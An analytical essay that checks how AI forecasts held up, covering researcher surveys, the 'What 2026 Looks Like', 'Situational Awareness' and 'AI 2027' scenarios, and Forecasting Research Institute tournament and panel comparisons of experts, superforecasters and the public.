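Researchers could be wrong about a task in their own daily work, such as writing simple Python code. In 2016 their median date for a 50% chance that AI could do this was 2026. Levermore judged that AI had done it by February 2023, which gives a delay ratio of at most 0.65.

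In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked again about Python and every other task on the 2016 list, including any that AI had already done, so that the surveys would stay comparable. The question "how many years until this is feasible?" is awkward when the answer is zero, and anyone who hadn't followed the latest systems would probably name a future date. Some of the later forecasts may therefore have been wrong on the day people gave them, more because respondents didn't know what AI could already do than because they predicted badly.

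The 2023 survey added harder tasks. Researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment processing site from scratch by 2028, and the same for downloading and fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular purpose) without help. AI agents can probably do both now, given the work they already do at Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, the forecasts were too late by perhaps two years out of five, which isn't a large error for such a fast-moving subject.

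Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper by 2042, 19 years after the survey. This forecast could turn out to be much less accurate. But OpenAI's agents still need a lot of human help with longer research tasks, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

### Mathematics

The surveyed researchers' worst error was about mathematics. In 2023 they thought it would take 17 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new home, 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 years to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each Millennium Prize problem in 2000. Todd reports that by December 2024, the median date for solving one was about 2054.

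AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years later. This problem is about whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases can break down. The Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan by two Dutch academics, lists both among the problems resolved that year "with substantial help from AI systems".

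| Task | Survey | Year with a 50% chance | When AI did it | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | 2066 | 2026 | About 0.2 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 | About 0.1 |
| Solve a famous open problem | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 | 0.11 |
| Solve a famous open problem | December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | 0.06 |

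The survey question can be read in more than one way, but each reading leads to the same conclusion about the forecast. The question gave a Millennium Prize problem only as an example, so solving another long-standing problem would also have counted, which makes the forecast look slightly worse. If the plural "problems" requires several solutions, Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. The survey defined "feasible" as something a laboratory could do within a year, so the milestone could have been reached as early as late 2025, a year before the proof.

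The researchers' forecast could look better only if it is read as requiring the AI to work alone. Brune and van Erven write of AI's "help", which leaves room for a human contribution. However, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), two mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observe in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. Even if a Millennium proof with no human involvement did not come until 2030, the delay ratio for the December 2024 forecast would be below 0.2.

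The 2016 forecast about theorems was less bad than the ratio suggests. The median researcher gave it a 10% chance within ten years, and it happened in about ten years. Things with a 10% chance do happen. It is harder to excuse the later surveys, whose respondents had seen much better systems. The date for solving a famous problem even seems to have moved back, from 2050 to about 2054, in a period when AI was improving quickly at competition mathematics. (The two figures may not come from exactly the same calculation, so the move could be smaller than it looks.)

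In 2023 AI Impacts also asked researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers. AI has since advanced fastest in coding and mathematics, though nobody has fully automated those jobs, so the answers could still prove right. Perhaps people see the difficulty of their own jobs most clearly, and assume that what is hard for them will be hard for a machine.

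Computer scientists outside deep learning had made the same assumption. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic about AI was when it started solving Millennium problems. He complains that people now treat each such result as something nobody ever doubted. The survey answers help correct that kind of forgetting because AI Impacts recorded them in advance.

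Very few people did better. Todd, who follows AI forecasts closely, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting the progress in July 2025, and notes that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### The moving date for HLMI

In the 2016 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Respondents seem to have changed their minds much more about AI in general than about what it would do next. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average date moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the dates moved later. They expected most of those tasks within about ten years, so the dates had less room to move earlier, but that doesn't explain why 11 moved later.

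The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance hardly changed, moving from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. The title of AI Impacts' report on the December 2024 survey includes the phrase "sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecasts moved earlier again. Repeated shifts in one direction may mean that the researchers were slow to take account of evidence they already had.

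### The people behind the median

Researchers disagree widely about when HLMI will arrive, which a median date can hide. In the fixed-probabilities version of the 2023 question, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. But 15% of respondents said seven years or less (about 2030), and another 15% said 50 years or more (the 2070s or later). Respondents didn't seem to realise how far apart they were, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

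A survey's median forecast can be poor even if some respondents are good forecasters. Imagine 100 researchers who all forecast the same set of events, 80% of which happen. Thirty of them understand the subject and give each event an 80% chance, so they are perfectly calibrated. The other 70 give each event a 20% chance. The 30 have a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. The median forecast is 20%, which scores 0.52, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Averaging the probabilities gives 38%, which scores 0.34, better than the median but still worse than answering 50%.

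Disagreement on this scale is normal for questions about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Whoever gave the earliest date for a Millennium problem in the 2023 survey isn't necessarily a good forecaster, since some people expect everything early. We would need to see how the same people did on many other questions, including ones where AI progress turned out to be slow, such as folding laundry. But the survey gave each respondent only four of its 39 tasks.

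## How have detailed scenarios by former laboratory staff held up?

A detailed scenario contains dozens of claims by one author or a small team, so it can reveal more about a forecaster's judgement than a survey, which collects a few answers each from many people. Three scenarios about AI are old enough to check: Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" (August 2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) and "AI 2027" (April 2025), by Kokotajlo and four co-authors.

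Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both used to work at OpenAI. Kokotajlo was hired for its policy team about a year after his 2021 essay, according to *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), so he wrote the essay as an outsider and "AI 2027" as a former insider who had worked on policy. Aschenbrenner had been a researcher on a team that studied how to control AI more capable than people. Kokotajlo wrote "AI 2027" with a team that included Scott Alexander, a blogger, and Eli Lifland, a superforecaster who ranks first in a forecasting programme run by the research institute RAND. Because the team was so mixed, it's hard to attribute the scenario's successes or failures to inside knowledge.

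### A scenario written before OpenAI

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims the scenario made about 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were entirely right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. (The post gives totals of eight and six for the last two groups, but its yearly figures add up to nine and seven.) The share that was entirely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024.

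Kokotajlo came close to predicting the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024. He expected language models to earn back their training costs within a year or so, and he foresaw the fight between the US and China over chips, though he put it in 2024 and it began in 2022. He wrote that in 2025 making models bigger would no longer be exciting. Developers would instead let them work longer before answering, in organised groups he called bureaucracies, which resemble today's teams of agents. Collier (2026) calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

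In the same interview, Kokotajlo reviewed the predictions he got wrong. He expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but most of the factories were late and the shortage got worse. He expected AI propaganda to become so effective that political camps would split into separate internets. He thought agents would come from training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. Some of his forecasts were also too low. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and more than a billion do.

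The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 is common knowledge, 2 is expert consensus, 3 is speculative but on trend, and 5 is prescient with no trend behind it. The grader then multiplied difficulty by a correctness score from 0 to 2. Correctness averaged 1.43 and the product averaged 3.37, so the average difficulty, weighted by correctness, was about 2.4. All the claims judged plainly wrong were rated at least 3 for difficulty. Kokotajlo's success therefore came largely from extrapolating sensibly, though claims probably look easier once they have come true.

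These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's future co-author, who did not check them all carefully. Other readers disagreed with some of the grades. The grader counted the claim that in 2024 "we don't see anything substantially bigger" among the most impressive, but Collier thinks some bigger models did appear. The grader thought no claim was especially bad, but listed the prediction that chatbot hype would fade in 2024 among those that seemed furthest off. A commenter thought that prediction was exactly right.

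### Aschenbrenner's essay and his fund

Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He added up expected gains from more computing power, better algorithms and "unhobbling" (removing restrictions that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools). In *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective*, Delisle (2025) compared Aschenbrenner's estimates with public data and found that they "mostly check out", but warned that such work is inherently noisy.

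*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026) rates three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The claim rated wrong was that open models, whose weights anyone can download, would fade away.

His revenue forecast shows how much a grade can depend on its date. He expected AI revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March 2026, three months before the deadline, *How did Leopold do?* (2026), an evaluation whose author had Claude do most of the analysis, called this "his clearest miss" because the best figure available was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by Todd's count. If Aschenbrenner meant the leading AI companies combined, he was right almost to the month, with a delay ratio of about 1. Neither of those two had reached $100 billion alone, which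 matters if he meant a single company.

A list of predictions in a *New Yorker* article makes Leopold Aschenbrenner's record look better than the scorecard does. The list, quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026), has four predictions for 2027: spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget, Chinese spies would target AI companies, traditional software firms would struggle, and AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. The article states that all four have happened. AI does outperform people with PhDs on many examinations, but not yet in research work, since OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks. The quoted list also leaves out open models.

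Aschenbrenner has backed his views with money, which suggests that he believes them but also gives him a reason to promote them. His hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and then lost 65% in the third quarter, according to Varun and to Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*. Those figures imply a gain of about 89% over the nine months. His opinions about AI hardly changed between June and September, so the fund's returns depend heavily on timing and on how much risk he took, which makes them a poor measure of the essay's accuracy.

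### How the AI Futures Project grades "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a fictional company that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They included numbers so that people could check the story as it went along. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, turn each number into a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For an event with a date, this amounts to

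pace multiplier = time predicted ÷ time taken

This multiplier is the inverse of the delay ratio. OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when "AI 2027" came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so the multiplier is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The choice of day matters over such short periods, since counting to the end of June gives nearly three months and a multiplier close to 0.5.

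| Metric | Prediction | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.33 to 0.5 |
| 80% time horizon, against the published curve | | | 0.66 |
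| 80% time horizon, against the model's own curve | | | 1.04 |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | | | Behind |
| Computing power | | | Mostly on pace |

AI scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 percentage points, about a fifth of the predicted 13. Other forecasters also overestimated progress on this benchmark in 2025.

The time horizon has two multipliers because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and didn't match any run of the forecasting model. Time horizons were slightly ahead of a typical run in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, but they progressed a third more slowly than the published graph predicted, a multiplier of 0.66. That is the fairer score for the forecast because the graph is what the public saw, while the other multiplier is evidence about the model.

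The speed-up from using AI is hard to grade because nobody knows exactly how large it was to begin with. After "AI 2027" came out, METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate for early 2025 after seeing the study, and its estimate for the end of that year was then about what it had originally assumed for the beginning. The project acknowledges that this arguably makes the grade too harsh, since AI did speed up research during 2025.

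### Why the choice of average matters

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged 15 predictions within categories and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on whether they used means or medians. Without the categories, the mean of the 15 predictions would have been 75% and the median 84%.

The difference comes mostly from computing power, which accounts for seven of the 15 predictions and was mostly on pace. If all seven had a multiplier of exactly 1, the other eight would have to average only 53% for the overall mean to be 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want computing power to hide slower progress elsewhere, because they are least sure how much ability a given amount of computing power will produce. That is a good reason, and it also led them to the figure that makes their predictions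 look less accurate.

A note added in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* regraded the predictions in full, put the pace at roughly 70–90% and kept 75% as the main figure. Part of the change comes from a different list of predictions. The team removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also graded the speed-up from AI separately for public and internal systems. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore doesn't by itself show that AI progress sped up.

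The biggest miss in August was public interest in AI, which the team had tracked with one survey question that showed no increase. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wondered whether they had chosen a bad question, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter replied that their impression came from the people they meet, and that the survey deserved more trust. Someone else had suggested leaving the item out, on the grounds that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would raise the measured pace again.

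These choices affect the forecasts. Kokotajlo calculates that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%.

### Authors as their own graders

The team publishes a spreadsheet of its quantitative predictions and rulings, so outsiders can check the arithmetic, but its judgements about the story are harder to check. In the scenario, mid-2025 advertisements show AI agents ordering a burrito, but few people use the agents. Lifland and Kokotajlo count this as correct, partly because the announcement of ChatGPT agent showed the agent booking a trip. Readers who remember the burrito may trust the chapters about 2027 more as a result, although the detail is almost unrelated to them. Some of the statements graded as correct, including one that the graders call "an easy one", were already true when the scenario was published.

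Other parts of the scenario were wrong. In it, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was at most about two months. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to computing power. By August 2026 the team had seen no sign of this. The team also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security it had predicted. As in his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted technology better than he predicted the responses of governments and the public.

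The best-known outside check reached a similar result on speed. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in autumn 2025 that the predictions for August had come true by the end of September, which it described as only a month behind. But the period from early April to the end of August is only five months, so taking six gives a speed multiplier of 0.83. The post also notes that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

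### A most likely path is not a median

A scenario based on the most likely dates can be a reasonable forecast even if events happen later than it describes, because the most likely date for an event is often earlier than the median date. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 22% in 2027, 17% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 39% later. The most likely year is 2027, but the event has only a 32% chance of happening by the end of that year, and the median falls in 2029.

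Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note to "AI 2027" in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had already suggested at the launch that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast" scenario. If that percentile was right, there was a four-in-five chance that progress would be slower than the scenario.

Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the scenario he helped to write has one in March 2027. In April 2025, March 2027 was 23 months away and the middle of 2030 was about 63, so his median implied about 37% of the scenario's pace. A measured pace of 65% or 75% would be slower than the scenario but faster than Lifland expected. FutureSearch (2025), which helped with the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

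A scenario built by choosing the most likely next step each time also tends to leave out delays. If ten independent setbacks each have a 10% chance of happening, the most likely story includes none of them, yet the chance of avoiding all ten is only 35%. This may help explain why "AI 2027" predicted progress that was too fast. It doesn't explain the 2021 essay, which Kokotajlo wrote in the same way and first published as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. According to its grader, that essay underestimated AI's abilities.

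Two scenarios are not enough to show that working at OpenAI turned Kokotajlo from slightly too cautious to too bold. The second scenario also had several authors and covered more technological change, though over a shorter period.

### Ahead of the scenario on one measure

In November 2026 the team reported that one development had come earlier than in "AI 2027". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the scenario, this happens five months later, in about April 2027. It took 19 months instead of 24, so progress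 by this measure was about 1.26 times as fast as in the scenario.

This concerns one company and one quantity, so it doesn't replace the 75% figure, which summarises many metrics since April 2025. METR's range is also wide enough that there may be no lead, and outsiders can't properly examine the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

If the estimate is right, though, the team moved away from its scenario just as the scenario was becoming more accurate. Its members pushed their forecast dates later during 2025 and brought them earlier again in 2026. As late as August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. That forecast would have a log score above 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a 50% forecast. The team responded by bringing its main forecasts forward to 2027.

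Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepts METR's findings but thinks people are reading too much into them. Part of the acceleration probably comes from Anthropic having more computing power for experiments. Faster AI research also doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts in other fields, where useful data may be much harder to collect. None of the grades for "AI 2027" yet provides evidence about the step from automated AI research to superintelligence.

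## Do insiders forecast AI better than superforecasters and the public?

The forecasts in the earlier sections can't be ranked against each other, because company leaders, surveyed researchers and scenario writers predicted different things. A fair comparison needs insiders and outsiders to answer the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute has arranged this twice, in a tournament in 2022 and in a panel that began in 2025. In October 2026, Todd made a looser comparison that also included the company leaders.

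### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. The institute's publications differ on the split, but *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, and people who study threats to human survival in general. Participants made forecasts alone and then revised them in teams, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive written arguments. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

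By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened on four questions about AI. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

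| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |
| Average log score (lower is better) | 1.55 | 2.60 | |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, giving each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance. But the experts gave every outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters did, typically 2.8 times as high based on the difference in log scores. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, but the outcomes weren't independent because better language models drove all four, so a factor of about three is a more sensible summary.

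The superforecasters had heard the arguments for faster progress. According to Hadshar, some teams pointed out that recent progress was impressive and that models might keep improving predictably as developers added data and computing power. Others replied that this argument relied too much on the recent past. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views about threats to humanity.

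### How many AI experts were there?

The experts' lead on AI may depend on very few people. Hadshar (2023) reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* that only five to nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters, and that five to seven specialists answered the questions about computing costs and efficiency. If similar numbers answered the four questions in the table, replacing one or two of the experts could have changed their figures noticeably. At least 23 AI specialists took part, since that many filled in a questionnaire afterwards, so most seem to have skipped the questions about dates.

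The tournament's experts weren't a random sample of insiders either. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about advanced AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who worry about powerful AI may expect it sooner, regardless of their technical experience. But this probably doesn't fully explain the experts' lead. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most concerned about AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

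### Why the groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and wasn't statistically significant.

A tie overall is compatible with a lead on AI, partly because the four AI outcomes were only about a tenth of the questions. Suppose every question counts equally and the experts lead by 1.04 on each of the four, as their log scores imply. They would lose the whole lead by doing worse by just 0.12 on each of the other 34. (The institute used a standardised score, so this is only an illustration.)

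Experts did worse than superforecasters on questions about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines captured only 10,000.

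In both fields, the experts predicted more technological change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate about climate technology, which didn't. A tendency among specialists to expect rapid advances in their own field would explain both results, even if the AI experts had no special insight. Two climate questions are too few to establish this tendency, but they are a good reason not to treat the AI result as proof of skill.

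Earlier research would also suggest a tie between specialists and good generalists. In Tetlock's study of political forecasts for one to five years ahead, experts had difficulty beating people from other fields, according to *Long range subjective probability* (2016). The paper adds that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

In the 2022 tournament, a comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse than the median participant, scoring 1.82 standard deviations lower, at about the third percentile. The score covers all subjects together, so it doesn't show how far behind they were on AI.

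### Trend extrapolation as a baseline

The institute also scored two methods that need no knowledge of the subject. The no-change method assumes that a quantity will stay at its latest value. Trend extrapolation assumes that it will keep changing at its recent rate. In its simplest form,

forecast = latest value + recent change per year × years ahead

Individual forecasters, whether experts or superforecasters, failed to beat trend extrapolation or the no-change method. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between the groups. The medians still didn't beat trend extrapolation, and the evidence that they beat the no-change method is weak.

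The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success therefore doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted recent progress in AI by extending a trend line. The no-change method must have failed on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot.

But participants' forecasts of spending on AI training were far below the trend. Hadshar compares them with estimates by Epoch AI, which extrapolated past growth of 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' predictions for 2024 to 2050 implied growth of about 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' implied about 6% to 20%. Participants argued that the largest training runs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that big companies were cutting costs and that growth at the past rate couldn't last.

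Extrapolation is a poor guide to training costs over a period as long as 26 years. If the largest training run cost $60 million in 2024 and the cost grew by 34% a year, a single run would cost about $120 billion in 2050. At 91% a year, it would cost more than the world's annual economic output.

The superforecasters also underestimated near-term training costs. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, while the experts' median forecast was $60 million. By one estimate that Hadshar gives, OpenAI had already spent about $50 million training GPT-4 by August 2022, while the tournament was still going on. Few people outside OpenAI could have known what GPT-4 cost, because the company hadn't released it yet, and Epoch AI's analysis of the spending trend also came later.

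Anyone who extrapolates also has to choose a scale. Todd admits that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose the best score goes from 2% to 4% in a year. Two forecasters could both follow that trend and still disagree about the score two years later, with one predicting 8% by adding two points a year and the other predicting 16% by doubling the score every year.

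### The panel's forecasts since 2025

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more participants than the tournament, and they get new questions every month. The institute uses proper scoring rules to tie their pay to their accuracy. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

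Most of the experts on this panel are economists or policy researchers, so comparing them with superforecasters gives only indirect evidence of how well people who build AI forecast it.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2030 | 2025 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | November to December 2025 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
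| The same at the end of 2030 | November to December 2025 | Experts 33% | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | April to May 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. AI passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than four years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Since the best score can't go down, the median expert's forecast was too low by at least 19 percentage points, and the median forecast from the public was too low by at least 44. The experts were clearly more accurate than the public, but people who relied on their forecast would still have been badly unprepared.

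To check whether the public's lower forecasts came from careless answers, the institute compared members of the public who had been accurate in other studies with those who had been inaccurate. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, which already made the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 out of date. Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was too low, and the averages for experts, superforecasters and the public were well below his, so none of the three groups did well.

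These forecasts were too low, but the size of the miss is uncertain because the test was too small to measure AI's improvement precisely. A reader commented that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts' 14% for 2026 amounted to about two. Before GPT-5.2, the best four models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them. If we treat the 15 problems as a random sample of equally hard ones, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate from 12% to 62%. Todd gives a best score of 53% at the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

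The time horizon question allows the most direct comparison because it has medians for all three groups. When the survey began on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR announced a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

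The horizon would have to double about every seven months to reach 3.4 hours in the roughly eight months that remained. With the new measurement, it doubled during the survey. Todd had forecast six hours for the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was on track. If he is right, experts and superforecasters were both about two and a half hours too low, and the six-minute difference between their forecasts is negligible by comparison.

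### The gap between experts and superforecasters

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave fast progress two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. By spring 2026, the experts on the panel no longer expected faster progress on time horizons than superforecasters did, and the superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon two years sooner than the experts. Part of this change may come from the different mix of experts, because the panel's many economists and policy researchers may be more cautious than the tournament's few AI specialists.

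But the superforecasters have also changed their minds faster. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked panel members how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap. The public's average rose by only 0.07.

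Nobody can score those answers until 2040, so we can't yet tell whether moving towards the experts made the superforecasters more accurate. But the shift is a reason to doubt that the 2022 result reflects a permanent difference between the groups. Superforecasters who knew little about language models before ChatGPT have since had several years to learn about them.

The panel's experts and superforecasters still disagree on some questions. The experts expect driverless vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the superforecasters expect 8%. If adoption is slow, the superforecasters may turn out to be closer, as they were on the climate questions.

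### Computer scientists and industry staff

Comparing the panel's computer scientists and industry staff with its economists and policy researchers would be a better test of inside knowledge. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that differences between these four groups are small and rarely statistically significant. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the same people answered many related questions.

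This is evidence against the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and people in the industry are enthusiastic. It is weaker evidence about people who work at the leading laboratories, because only about a quarter of the industry group worked at one of the five leading AI companies. The group was also small. For the second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry. If half of the computer scientists expected some milestone by 2030, the share among industry staff would have to differ by about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the share among laboratory staff would have to differ by even more.

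Finally, only 57 of the 1,640 people in industry whom the institute identified completed a survey, or about 3%, compared with about 8% of the computer scientists. The institute adjusted its results for differences between those who took part and those who didn't, and its main conclusions stayed the same. But it can adjust only for characteristics it has on record, which don't include what people have seen inside their companies.

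These comparisons also show what each group expects, not how accurate its forecasts have been. The institute plans to compare the groups' accuracy as more questions resolve. Until it does, the panel can't show whether computer scientists or industry staff forecast AI better than other experts.

### Todd's ranking

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders overestimated it, and by a little. His evidence includes the panel's forecasts, the December 2024 survey of researchers, "AI 2027" and predictions of his own, several of which he admits were much too low.

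His ranking of experts above superforecasters agrees with the 2022 tournament but not with the panel's forecasts of time horizons in 2026, where the superforecasters were slightly closer. The ranking is therefore more useful for describing past forecasts than for deciding whom to believe now.

The result also depends on which forecasts are compared. Todd's examples of what AI can do come mostly from mathematics and programming, where progress has been unusually fast. He also includes the economy. He and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on output or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. Forecasts about household robots or drug development might have given a different result, as those about robotics did in the 2016 survey of researchers.

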